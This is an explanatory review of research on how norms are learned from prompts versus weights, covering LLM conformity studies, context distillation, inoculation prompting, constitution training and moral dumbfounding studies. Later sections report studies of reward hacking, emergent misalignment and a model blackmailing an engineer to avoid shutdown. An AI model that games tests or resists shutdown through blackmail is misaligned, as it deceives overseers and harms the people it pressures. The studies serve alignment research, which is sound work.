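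A network can absorb a norm from cases in training and then apply it as strictly as a rule, even though nobody has stated one. These results therefore do not fit the simple picture in which rules come from the context and case-by-case judgement comes from the weights. Cases in a prompt may fail to convey the rule behind them, especially to a small model, so a developer who knows the rule has a reason to write it down. That reason is an inference, because the experiment never put a written rule in the prompt. The experiment also did not test what the large language model had learned in its weights.

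### Facts that models can use in only one direction

When models learn a statement through fine-tuning, they often fail to infer the same relation in reverse. For example, a model that learns that elders eat before the young may not infer, as a person would, that the young eat after elders. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared fine-tuning with prompting by giving Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same information each way.

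One of their tests used 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities from earlier research. For some celebrities, the training text always put the name before the description, as in a sentence saying Daphne Barrington directed a certain film. The test gave the description and asked for the name. The model was right nearly every time when the whole dataset was in its prompt, but almost never after fine-tuning, because it then preferred wrong names that had appeared at the end of sentences in training.

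The gap was smaller in other tests by Lampinen and colleagues, who built a system of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense, and spread the facts over 2,200 short documents. Prompting still gave better results than fine-tuning on reversed statements and on conclusions that combined two facts, but the fine-tuned model now did better than chance on reversals. Related facts in other documents may have given it another way to reach the answer. When the only fact given about a category was its parent category, both methods did poorly.

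On some questions, including those that combined facts, a smaller version of the model did better after fine-tuning than with the documents in its prompt. Fine-tuning the larger model worked much better when the researchers had a model write out reversals and other consequences of the training text and added these to the training data. This often gave better results than putting the documents in the prompt.

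One preliminary experiment is closer to learning a norm from cases. The model had to work out, from examples, an invented procedure for transforming mathematical expressions that turned a sine into a "meep" and swapped the base and exponent of a power. With few examples, prompting worked better than fine-tuning. More examples steadily improved the fine-tuned model but made little difference when added to the prompt.

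These tests suggest that a stated rule is more flexible in the prompt than trained into the weights, since a capable model can reverse a rule in the prompt or combine it with others. A developer who trains a rule into the weights should include its consequences in the training text. For a norm taught by cases, the number of cases matters more. The evidence is indirect, since most of the tests concern facts and none involves approval or disapproval.

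Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, give a formula that applies to both methods. They measure how many bits of information a model saves when it predicts new cases $Q$ after learning from some data, compared with the same model without the data. If $Z$ is what the model retains, in its context or its weights, the average saving is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Gamma] = I(Q;Z) + \mathrm{KL}(P_Q^{*} \,\|\, p_0) - \mathrm{dec}$$

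$I(Q;Z)$ is the information that $Z$ contains about the new cases. The second term measures how far the model's original predictions, $p_0$, were from the true overall distribution of answers, $P_Q^{*}$. Data can correct this error even if they contain no information about the particular case, for example by showing that every answer is either "rude" or "polite". The last term, $\mathrm{dec}$, is the loss from not making the best use of what the model has retained. The failed reversals look like this kind of loss, because the fine-tuned model had learned the sentence about Daphne Barrington but could not use it to answer the question.

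Under the formula, neither the context nor the weights are always better. In a test on the air pressure around wings, Chlon and Huang found that a model trained on 128 designs always beat one that read the designs in its context. With 32 designs, the model that used its context won in two runs out of three. In another test, a network had to reconstruct the shape of a chair from groups of measured points. One group that included the relevant feature reduced the loss in predicting it from 4.99 bits to 0.05, while eight groups that missed the feature raised the loss to 9.06. Similarly, a few well-chosen cases in a prompt may teach a norm better than a larger number that leave out what the norm depends on.

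### Can a model absorb a norm that its own community never enforced?

A model can absorb a pattern of human behaviour without belonging to any group that enforces it. For this reason, Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, do not count every absorbed pattern as a norm. They adapt a definition from research on animals, and it has three conditions:

1. Members of a group behave alike.
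2. The group maintains the behaviour socially. Members can affect one another, each has something at stake, and others can reward or punish them by affecting that stake.
3. A different group in similar conditions could have settled on a different behaviour.

Animals that all drink at the only water hole fail the second condition, because the landscape explains their behaviour. Trading firms that race to react faster than their rivals fail the third, because competition pushes every such market towards the highest possible speed.

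A *stake* here is anything whose gain or loss changes what an agent does. Anagnou and Salge claim only that models may act as if something mattered, not that they want anything. Some stakes exist only in the context. If a prompt tells a model to earn as many points as possible, the points stop mattering once the instruction is gone. *Emulated stakes* come from training and persist from one context to the next. Many prompts draw on both. For example, a prompt may warn a model that nobody will listen to inappropriate remarks, but how much being heard affects the model's behaviour depends on its weights.

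Andrea Baronchelli and colleagues ran an experiment that meets all three conditions. They paired agents from a group of 24 and had each choose one of ten names. Both agents gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Groups settled on a shared name, and different runs could produce different names. Anagnou and Salge count this as a norm, but it reveals little about the norms models already have, because the prompt supplied the incentive to match.

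### Conformity without a group

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch found that people often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. In *Conformity in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) adapted his experiment for four families of models with 7 to 9 billion weights. For factual questions, they kept only those that a model answered correctly by itself. They then put each question at the end of an invented conversation in which up to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer.

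Every model conformed to some extent, and generally more as the group grew. A model that correctly named Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge switched to King's College when the others chose it. When the participants gave a variety of wrong answers, adding more of them made little difference, so the format of the conversation did not explain the conformity. Models conformed less on questions where they were initially confident. Across 57 subjects, one Llama model tended to conform more in those where it was less accurate (a correlation of −0.78).

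Anagnou and Salge argue that this conformity is not a norm, because the other participants were lines of text that could not respond to the model, reward it or punish it. Asch's volunteers sat among real people who might think less of them. The model tends to conform because it was trained on the writing of people who cared what others thought of them and whose communities enforced agreement. Anagnou and Salge call this an *emulated regularity*, a human pattern that a model reproduces without the enforcement that once sustained it.

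They conclude that the tendency to conform comes from pre-training, because the prompt did not ask for agreement and instruction tuning reduced the tendency. Conformity fell a lot in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only a little in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little before tuning.

Another finding by Zhu and colleagues suggests that part of the effect is simply a tendency to repeat whatever occurs several times in the prompt. They replaced the list of identical answers with one sentence in which an organiser reported that all the earlier participants had chosen that answer, and conformity fell. A tendency to seek the group's approval should have persisted, because the majority was as large as before.

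### Does it matter who is watching?

People can agree with a group to get the right answer, which psychologists call *informational* conformity, or to be accepted, which they call *normative* conformity. The two are hard to tell apart when a question has a correct answer, so Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on matters of taste, such as whether a meeting should display a banana or an apple. The prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that its colleagues preferred the other.

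The researchers then changed one sentence at a time. Four of the six models switched to their colleagues' choice more often when the ballot showed their names than when it was secret. Five switched more often when the vote would count in a performance review than when it would not. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. The smaller of two Llama models never conformed, even in the test for informational conformity, where its colleagues had seen the room and knew more about it.

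This is better evidence for an emulated stake than the first experiment, because the colleagues' opinions stayed the same while the social consequences changed. Bito and colleagues also found that, in one Llama model, the named ballot and the colleagues' extra knowledge shifted its early internal processing in different directions. They ran each version 120 times, but five of the six models used settings that make the output almost the same every time, so the repetitions add less evidence than 120 independent runs would. A model might also have read the sentence about a performance review as a hint about what the prompt's writer wanted.

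More recent results make acceptance look less important. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the frontier models it tested conformed to answers close to what they would have said anyway, but hardly moved towards distant ones. Ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five, and in many cases less so, which differs from the effect of group size in the earlier experiment.

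### Is fine-tuning a form of enforcement?

Raters who reward a model's polite answers seem to be enforcing a norm as a community does. Anagnou and Salge accept that this is social maintenance, but of an unusual kind. A trainer who gives a dog a treat for sitting uses something the dog already cares about. Developers who reward a model also decide what counts as a reward, so they supply the model's stake in the norm as well as the enforcement, much as the prompt did in the naming experiment.

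The model no longer receives the reward once people start using it, but it keeps a learned tendency to act as if pleasing the user mattered. Anagnou and Salge again call the resulting behaviour an emulated regularity. That behaviour could become a norm among the people and models now interacting if they react to what the model does and their reactions change how it behaves.

Leibo and colleagues can explain all of this without stakes. In their theory, the sentence about a performance review has an effect only because it makes agreement a more likely continuation. In practice, this account can be hard to tell apart from one based on stakes, because Anagnou and Salge also detect a stake by checking whether a threat to it changes behaviour.

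They disagree more clearly about what a model's weights contain. Leibo and colleagues assume that a model trained on enough of a culture's writing is a good proxy for the network its adults share, which would let them treat conformity in the weights as an implicit norm of that culture. Anagnou and Salge hold that being a proxy for a community does not make a model a member of it. The distinction matters little to a researcher who uses a model to simulate people, but more to someone who wants to know which norms a group of models will enforce among themselves.

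The definitions also differ on some human behaviour. Leibo and colleagues count skilful woodworking as normative, but it seems to fail Anagnou and Salge's third condition, since carpenters everywhere may arrive at the same joint simply because it holds.

Anagnou and Salge propose testing whether conformity can become a norm among models by putting them in a group whose members can reward or punish disagreement, and then removing that power. If the models went on agreeing just as much, current enforcement would not explain their agreement. The researchers would have to measure what the models do, because a model may apologise and promise to change when punished, and then carry on as before.

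## Can a written rule become an absorbed norm?

A rule that a person once had to remember can become a habit she follows without remembering it. Leibo and colleagues call this *consolidation* and describe it as a kind of training, in which a person's network absorbs whatever she retrieves often enough. Developers can train a written rule into a language model in much the same way. Developers' experiments also show that repetition is not enough, because a model may absorb little from thousands of examples if the rule is still in the prompt during training.

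### Consolidation and the virtual lesion

Suppose a new employee reads that staff must not discuss clients in the lift. For the first few weeks, she has to recall the rule whenever a colleague mentions a client there. A year later, she changes the subject without thinking of the rule. In the theory, the rule began as a sentence in her memory store, *M*. Leibo and colleagues propose to model the change by fine-tuning *p* on what she retrieved and what she then did. Once the rule is in the weights, she follows it even when she would have failed to recall it, and her working memory is free for other things.

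The same process turns memories of particular events into general knowledge. Someone might learn that Paris is the capital of France from a book, a television programme and a friend. As she recalls these occasions, her network absorbs what they have in common, until she can name the capital without recalling any of them.

To tell the two stages apart, Leibo and colleagues imagine a *virtual lesion*, which deletes one memory from *M* and leaves everything else alone. Once the lesion deletes the rule about lifts, the employee will still change the subject if the rule has consolidated. Otherwise, she will chat about clients as if she had never read it.

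However, a researcher would have to delete every copy of the rule, since otherwise the employee might be retrieving one that remained. The model saves each completed workspace as a new memory, and every workspace in which the employee recalled the rule contains a copy of it. After a few months, her memory store might hold dozens of copies.

Leibo and colleagues say that a consolidated rule has become an implicit norm. This fits their account of how norms affect behaviour, but not their definition, under which a norm is explicit as long as its community shares an exact wording. The rule about lifts is still in the staff handbook, so it is still explicit, even though consolidation has changed how it affects one employee. It would become implicit only if everyone forgot the wording but still disapproved of the same conversations.

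### The comparison with the brain

The theory takes the idea of consolidation from neuroscience. Leibo and colleagues identify the memory store with the brain's hippocampus, which records new events quickly, and the network with the neocortex, which learns slowly from many repetitions. James McClelland and colleagues described these *complementary learning systems* in 1995. Having both lets a brain learn something new immediately without disturbing what it already knows.

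People with damage to the hippocampus keep memories that consolidated before the damage, but they can hold new ones only while they keep rehearsing them. *A Coupled Neural Field Model for the Standard Consolidation Theory* (2024) reproduces this effect in a simulation. When the researchers cut the simulated connections between the hippocampus and the neocortex early in consolidation, the neocortex could not recover a whole stored pattern from one part of it, but it could when they cut them at the end. The simulation shows that the proposed mechanism can produce the effect. Because the researchers built it to express the standard consolidation theory, it is not independent evidence that real brains work this way.

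For rules in particular, Leibo and colleagues rely on a 2009 study by Adrien Peyrache and colleagues, which found that, in short bursts during deep sleep, the hippocampus reactivated patterns associated with learning to follow a new rule. Leibo and colleagues interpret these bursts as the repetition that the neocortex needs. This is plausible, but replay during sleep does not show that the rule later works without the hippocampus, which a lesion would test.

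Damage to the front of the brain roughly matches the opposite lesion, which would remove absorbed norms but leave remembered rules intact. Leibo and colleagues cite patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, one of whom swept a member of staff off her feet to hug and kiss her. In their account, such patients can still behave properly by concentrating on the rules, but this is tiring and often fails. Some of their other evidence fits less well, because people with prefrontal damage also have trouble adapting when rules change. That looks more like a problem with explicit rules than the loss of an old habit.

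The comparison is also loose on pattern completion. *Position* (2026), a paper on memory in brains and machines, describes the hippocampus as completing patterns itself, because it can rebuild an entire memory from a few active neurons. In the theory, only the network completes patterns, while the memory store returns the closest match to a query.

A more important difference is that brains consolidate by themselves. A chatbot can follow the same rule in a million conversations, and its weights will not change unless a developer trains it on the results. The developer also has to decide what the model should practise, how often, and which parts of the original text to leave in.

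### Training a rule into the weights

*Context distillation* trains a model that cannot see a rule to behave as the same model does when it can. Let $r$ be the rule, $x$ a situation and $y$ a possible response. The original model, with the rule in its prompt, gives each response the probability $p_{\text{old}}(y \mid r, x)$. The developer wants a new model whose probabilities without the rule, $p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$, are as close to these as possible. The usual measure of the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

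$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid r,x)\,\|\,p_{\text{new}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid r,x)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{old}}(y \mid r,x)}{p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. Training minimizes its average over many situations.

The logarithm of the fraction is a difference of two logarithms, and only the second contains the new model. The old model does not change during training, so minimising the divergence comes to the same thing as minimising

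$$-\sum_y p_{\text{old}}(y \mid r,x)\,\log p_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)$$

A developer can put a rule in the prompt, collect the model's responses, delete the rule, and fine-tune the model to give the same responses without it. The fine-tuning uses the ordinary training loss for predicting text, averaged over the responses that the original model wrote with the rule in the prompt.

Context distillation works because the rule is deleted from the training examples, a step missing from the theory's account of consolidation. If a developer trained the network on complete workspaces that still contained the retrieved rule, the network would be trained to follow a rule in its workspace, which it could already do. It might also learn to generate the rule in the right situations and then follow it, but the rule would still be acting through the workspace. Leibo and colleagues do not commit to a particular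 training method, so they could adopt context distillation without changing the rest of the theory.

Training a model on the words of a rule differs from putting the rule in its prompt. Amanda Askell and colleagues, who introduced context distillation in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), illustrated this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts with near certainty that 64 comes next. A model fine-tuned on the list does not start its next answer with 64, because it has learned that such lists are common, not that it is in the middle of one. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on the sentence "It is forbidden to eat apples" may become more likely to write that sentence without becoming less likely to write that Alice eats one.

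### How much of the rule has the model absorbed?

A developer can carry out the virtual lesion on a language model by leaving the rule out of the prompt. Suppose that before training a model complies 10% of the time without the rule and 90% of the time with it. After context distillation, it complies 85% of the time without the rule. On the scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds used earlier to separate a rule's effect from prior tendencies, the share that it has absorbed is

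$$\frac{\ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}}{\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} - \ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}} = \frac{1.73 + 2.20}{2.20 + 2.20} \approx 0.89$$

Measured in log-odds, training has moved about 89% of the rule's effect into the weights. In percentage points, the share would be 75 out of 80, or 94%. The log-odds figure is lower because the last few points of compliance count for more on that scale.

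These numbers are invented, and a real test would need some precautions. The test situations should be new to the model, because it could have memorised responses to those it was trained on. The developer should also train a second copy on the same training situations, with responses written without the rule, in case any training of this kind raises compliance. If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, someone should check whether it recites the rule there. If it does, the rule is still affecting the answer through the context, and a high score would not show that the weights alone produce the behaviour.

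In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) compared a model's performance with and without instructions in its prompt. They gave a model with 11 billion weights ten tasks and scored its answers by how much their wording overlapped with reference answers. The average score was 43.4 with instructions and examples in the prompt, and 9.0 without them, because the model had no way of knowing what the task was. After context distillation, the model scored 34.7 without instructions, so it kept about three quarters of the gain the prompt had provided.

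Snell and colleagues also distilled explanations of why particular answers were right or wrong. The more these explanations helped with a task when they were in the prompt, the more the model tended to improve on that task after distillation (a correlation of 0.75). We would expect this from the formula, since the new model learns to copy the old one. If the old model fails to follow a rule or applies it wrongly, the new model learns to do the same.

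A model can seem to have absorbed a rule when it has learned something else. In another experiment, Snell and colleagues taught a model to carry out four tasks, each in response to a number, and then shuffled the numbers and trained it again. In one version, each number always came with the same kind of text, such as tweets. In the other, each number came with all four kinds. When the number matched the text, the two models were almost equally accurate, at 68% and 70%. When the researchers gave the wrong number, the first model still carried out the task that usually went with the text 61% of the time, compared with 16% for the second. The first model had mostly learned to recognise the text and ignore the number. Similarly, if a rule about quietness appears only in stories about funerals, a model could learn to respond to the funerals instead of the rule.

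### From prompts to constitutions

Askell and colleagues used a prompt of fourteen conversations in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt took up part of the limited text that the model could read, so they trained the model to respond the same way without it. This distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of their tests, though not all. People who compared the two in conversation slightly preferred the prompted model.

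Other researchers soon extended the method to short prompts that gave a model a persona and to adding new facts, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024). In the version in *RoDeL* (2026), one copy of a model answers questions with a document in its context, while another learns to give the same answers without it. The original weights stay fixed, and everything the second copy learns goes into a small set of extra weights called an adapter, so detaching the adapter undoes the absorption.

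Developers now use similar methods with much longer texts. Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a document about the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The document describes its own role in training as crucial.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a recent procedure for training a model on a constitution, in three stages:

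1. The researchers fine-tune the model on invented documents that describe the constitution's rules in various settings.
2. They have a model answer questions with the constitution in its prompt and reason about it. They keep the responses that are consistent with the constitution and train on them with the constitution removed.
3. They use reinforcement learning, in which another model checks each answer against the constitution and the check determines the reward.

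Only the middle stage is context distillation. A developer who waited until the end to run a lesion test could not tell which stage had produced the behaviour.

### When the instruction stays in the prompt

Including an instruction in the prompt during training can prevent a model from absorbing the behaviour it describes. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and kept them in ordinary conversation. The researchers then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish." added to each prompt. When they removed this sentence after training, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the added sentence was about capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish but not in capitals.

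Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training changes the weights less. Suppose the model chooses between Spanish and English, and gives Spanish the probability $q$. When the training answer is in Spanish, the loss is $-\log q$, and its slope with respect to the log-odds of Spanish is $-(1-q)$. If $q$ is 0.01, as it might be for an English question with no instruction, the upward push on the log-odds is 0.99. If the instruction has already raised $q$ to 0.99, the push is only 0.01.

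Context distillation uses the same principle in reverse. When a developer deletes the rule before training, the model's responses become unlikely given the prompt, so the weights have to change to make them likely. Inoculation adds an instruction that already accounts for the responses. A developer could therefore use the same obedient answers to train the rule into the model or largely keep it out, depending on whether the prompts still contain the rule.

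Inoculation is meant to stop bad behaviour from spreading. Earlier researchers had found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became hostile in unrelated conversations, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues started every training prompt with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and removed the sentence after training. The models still wrote insecure code but were hostile much less often. A longer prompt describing a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a very similar prompt that did not mention errors failed.

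They also tested whether the instruction had to describe the behaviour directly. They taught a smaller model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" was weaker than an instruction to use capitals. The result for Bob supports the idea that an instruction works through what the model already expects, but the researchers could not explain why the effect was weaker for Alice.

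Another group found the same effect independently. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, studied behaviours that included *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how people score its work, such as by writing a program that passes the one test it can see but fails on everything else. They trained models on such programs with prompts that asked for this behaviour. These models later wrote correct programs more often than models trained without the request.

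In four comparisons, instructions that brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. One would expect this if the effect depends on surprise. A fifth case is harder to explain, because none of the instructions made an untuned version of the model Qwen 2 cheat before training, yet they still reduced cheating when Wichers and colleagues trained with them. The model may have learned early in training to follow instructions, which could then have had their usual effect, but the researchers did not test this.

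Inoculation is unreliable in some respects. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Tan and colleagues found that later prompts could bring back the hostile behaviour, including some prompts that did not call for it and had not appeared in training. Their models may therefore have learned to show the behaviour only in certain contexts. A lesion test that removes only the original instruction would not detect this.

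These results are a problem for the idea that whatever often enters the workspace ends up in the weights. If the employee thinks of the handbook every time she changes the subject, her network already predicts the change and has little left to learn. She would absorb the rule better when she does the right thing before the handbook's sentence comes to mind, or through replay that leaves the sentence out. Nobody knows whether people learn this way, but the theory models them as language models, so it needs an explanation of why they would not.

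### Repetition or reasons?

Leibo and colleagues write, "Repetition changes implicit norms, not reflection." They add that a sound argument is no more likely than an unsound one to shift an absorbed norm in its direction. If they are right, training on many examples of good conduct should instill a norm, and including good reasons for the conduct should make little difference.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe experiments at Anthropic that tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios. Each offered the model an unethical way to reach a goal, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. The model misbehaved in 22% of the scenarios on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15%.

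The researchers next produced new examples with extra instructions in the prompt, such as to be open about uncertainty and to respect established rules. They again kept only the examples in which the assistant did the right thing, and they removed the extra instructions before training. With the best set of instructions, the rate of misbehaviour fell to about 3%. The assistant behaved the same way in both sets of examples, but it was more likely to explain its ethical reasons in the second. The amount of data does not seem to explain the difference, because the results were similar when the researchers cut each dataset to 8,000 examples.

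In a smaller set of examples, the assistant advised a user who was tempted, rather than being tempted itself. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this advice improved behaviour as much as 85 million tokens of the earlier examples. Much of the benefit depended on having Claude rewrite each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When Kutasov and colleagues left this step out, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 times as high.

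Training on statements rather than examples also changed behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems, then on ordinary conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Some of the improvement may have come from the conduct in the stories, so this is weaker evidence for the effect of statements alone.

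How much these results count against Leibo and colleagues depends on what they mean by reflection. If they mean thinking something over at the moment of decision, the results are compatible with their view, because the model changed only after training on many texts. The results do not fit a version of their view in which repeating the conduct is enough, because examples with reasons had far more effect than about the same number of examples without them. The claim about unsound arguments remains open. To test it, researchers would have to train two copies of a model on the same conduct, one with good reasons and the other with bad reasons of equal length.

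Declarative training has also failed in some cases. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), researchers wrote roughly 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They hoped that a model trained on these documents could later learn to cheat on tests without becoming worse in other ways, as an inoculation prompt might allow. The documents did not have this effect. In a similar comparison in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), an instruction in the prompt prevented the spread of bad behaviour better than earlier training on documents.

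A model can evidently learn that a behaviour is acceptable without using this knowledge when its training rewards the behaviour. An instruction in the prompt is present in every example and changes what the model predicts at that moment, whereas what it learned from earlier documents may have no effect, even though it is already in the weights. A person can similarly know a rule but fail to recall it in time.

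### Laws that change attitudes

Leibo and colleagues expect laws to consolidate as well. People may think a new law is misguided and obey it only when someone might enforce it. After enough repetition, they obey it in private too, and many come to agree with it. Observing what people do in private is a rough substitute for the virtual lesion, because the enforcers are absent but people still remember the law. Checking whether people still behave as the law required after its repeal would be another.

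Leibo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Eugene Ofosu and colleagues as evidence that governments can lead public opinion as well as follow it. American states legalised same-sex marriage at different times, so researchers could compare how attitudes changed with the law. Leibo and colleagues think the results support the claim that legalisation caused attitudes to change.

Even if they are right about the cause, consolidation through repeated use is an unlikely explanation. The law allowed some couples to marry but required nothing new of most other people, so they had no rule to follow repeatedly. They may instead have taken the law as a sign of what their community approved of, or gradually got used to seeing married same-sex couples. In the theory's terms, they would have absorbed a norm from sanctions and examples, not from practising a written rule. A law could also have the opposite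 effect, since people who feel that outsiders have imposed it on them may become more hostile to what it permits.

Distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic are closer to what the theory describes, because people had to act on them many times a day. Leibo and colleagues note that these laws sometimes changed before informal norms did. This order is only weak evidence that the laws changed the norms, because fear of infection gave people a reason to keep apart anyway. The experiments on inoculation suggest a more specific test. Shoppers who had always queued on marks painted on the floor might have learned to follow the marks rather than to keep their distance, and a researcher could find out by watching how far apart they stood in a shop without marks.

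## Can people and models put their absorbed norms into words?

People can often state a norm they follow without thinking. Most adults would leave a stranger's purse alone even if they weren't considering the law, but all of them can say "do not steal". Having no exact wording and acting through the weights are separate properties, and a norm can have either without the other, though Leibo and colleagues tend to treat them as one.

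### Wording and storage

The table sorts norms by whether the community has an exact wording for them and by where in a particular person or model their influence comes from.

| | Exact shared wording | No exact shared wording |
|---|---|---|
| Acts through the context | A new staff rule that an employee has to recall | Three tactful refusals in a chatbot's prompt, with no instruction |
| Acts through the weights | "Do not steal", for an adult who never has to recall it | How close to stand when talking |

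The theory fits the top left and bottom right cells best. In the 2024 version, Leibo and colleagues write that explicit conventions depend on retrieved memories and are "thus always precisely articulable", while implicit ones depend on the weights and may not be. They use where a person stores a pattern to infer whether it can be put into words.

This inference fails for remembered examples. Everything in the memory store is text, so a person can recite whatever she retrieves, but she may recall an episode without being able to state a standard. A guest who remembers that a joke about money once silenced a dinner party may keep quiet at the next one without having any rule about which jokes to avoid. The theory can describe her behavior as in-context learning, but it doesn't settle whether her norm is implicit or explicit, because the norm counts as implicit under the theory's wording but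 explicit under its mechanism.

Someone can absorb a norm such as "Do not steal" and still put it into words. The same is true of the theory's own example, the capital of France, since someone who has absorbed that fact can still state it in a full sentence.

A defender could reply that there are two norms against theft, the court's and the bystander's. The 2024 definition requires standard language that people use "when determining" whether someone has complied. A bystander who shouts at a purse-snatcher isn't using any such language, so her norm would be implicit even though she could put it into words. This reading leaves the bottom left cell empty, but it contradicts the same paper's glossary, which defines an implicit norm as one that people cannot state.

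The theory would do better to treat the link between wording and storage as a tendency. A norm that people can tell each other usually enters through the memory store, while most people eventually absorb a norm that has to spread by example. The theory would lose little by this change, because its claims about how norms act depend only on where a person holds them. Researchers would need to test the two properties separately, using the virtual lesion to find where a norm acts from and asking many members of a community to write down the rule independently to see whether they share a wording.

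### Julie and Mark

Leibo and colleagues rely on moral dumbfounding as evidence that people have norms they cannot put into words. In the classic study, *Moral dumbfounding* (2000), Björklund, Haidt and Murphy interviewed about 30 undergraduates at the University of Virginia.

*The causal cognition of wrong doing* lists the five tasks the students discussed. One was a dilemma about Heinz, a man who can save his wife's life only by stealing a drug. The researchers expected the students to weigh it calmly. They designed the other four to provoke a strong reaction that the students would struggle to explain. Two of these were stories, one about cannibalism and one about incest. In another, the experimenter dipped a sterilised cockroach in juice and invited the students to drink it. In the last, the experimenter invited them to sign away their souls after death.

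In the incest story, which became famous, Julie and Mark, a brother and sister at college, are travelling in France and decide to have sex once. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. An interviewer played devil's advocate and used details from the story to answer each objection. If a student mentioned inbreeding, the interviewer could point to the contraception.

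At the start, 20% of the students thought Julie and Mark had done nothing wrong. By the end 32% did, so 68% still condemned them. Many had dropped one reason after another and said something like "I can't explain it, I just know it's wrong". Haidt (2001) used the result in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* to support the hypothesis that moral reasoning does not cause moral judgment. Psychologists discussed the finding widely, but for almost two decades the only evidence for it was this small study, which had never been peer reviewed.

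### Did the students have reasons after all?

In *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015) suspected that the students had never believed the story. They asked 24 undergraduates to rate, from 0 to 100, how believable its claims were. The average rating was 83 for the claim that the siblings would keep the secret, but only 25 for the claim that their relationship would not suffer and 20 for the claim that nothing bad would follow for them or those close to them.

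Next, they repeated the devil's advocate interview with 28 students. Of these, 21 disapproved of the act, and none of them changed their minds. Fifteen of the 21 chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong, which looks like dumbfounding. But all 21 also said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences, so the argument had not changed their beliefs. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency, most explained that they had felt pressed to drop their reasons, or had assumed they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred.

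Several students had objected that the act *could* have caused harm. That reason should still have counted after the argument, just as people object to drunk driving even when the driver gets home safely. *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding* (Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2019) also explains the effect by people's belief that such acts risk harm.

In a third study, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who had no reason to object. They surveyed 53 students over a semester and found 14 who believed that the siblings had come to no harm and that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of these 14 had still condemned the act. In interviews, one withdrew the judgment, one gave up the principle about harm, and one explained that he had only been reporting what society thinks. The fourth kept his judgment and could not or would not reconcile it with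 his other answers. Royzman and colleagues put the rate of dumbfounding at 1 in 53, or about 2%.

That figure is less decisive than it sounds, because the 53 include everyone who never objected and everyone the screening ruled out. Only four people could have been dumbfounded, too few to estimate a rate. The study does show that the original interview could not distinguish people who had no reasons from people who had stopped mentioning theirs.

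### What remains of dumbfounding

Cillian McHugh and colleagues have since run larger studies with a narrower measure. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they repeated the interviews with four scenarios and found that people admitted having no reason 17% of the time. They then ran the task on a computer, where participants could say that nothing was wrong, that they had a reason, or that the act was wrong but they had no reason. About 20% of a college sample and 16% of an online sample chose the last option.

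They also challenged how Royzman's group had screened people out. *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) argues that endorsing a reason is not enough to show that it guided the judgment, since people may accept a plausible reason when someone offers it. They estimated a false exclusion rate of 50% for Royzman's criteria and less than 10% for their own. Some people still gave dumbfounded answers under the new criteria.

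All of these participants came from Western countries, so McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the computer task in China, in India, and with a mixed group mostly from the Middle East and North Africa. Depending on the scenario and the sample, 9% to 38% of people said the act was wrong but they could not think of a reason. About half of the Chinese and Indian participants who saw all four scenarios gave this answer at least once.

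These results show that a minority of people in several cultures will admit to having no reason. McHugh and colleagues tested whether the rates were above zero, but a few careless clicks on a multiple-choice question would be enough to pass that test. Someone who chooses "I can't think of a reason" may also have an unspoken doubt about the story, as Royzman's students did. The effect is probably real but far less common than the original figure of 68%.

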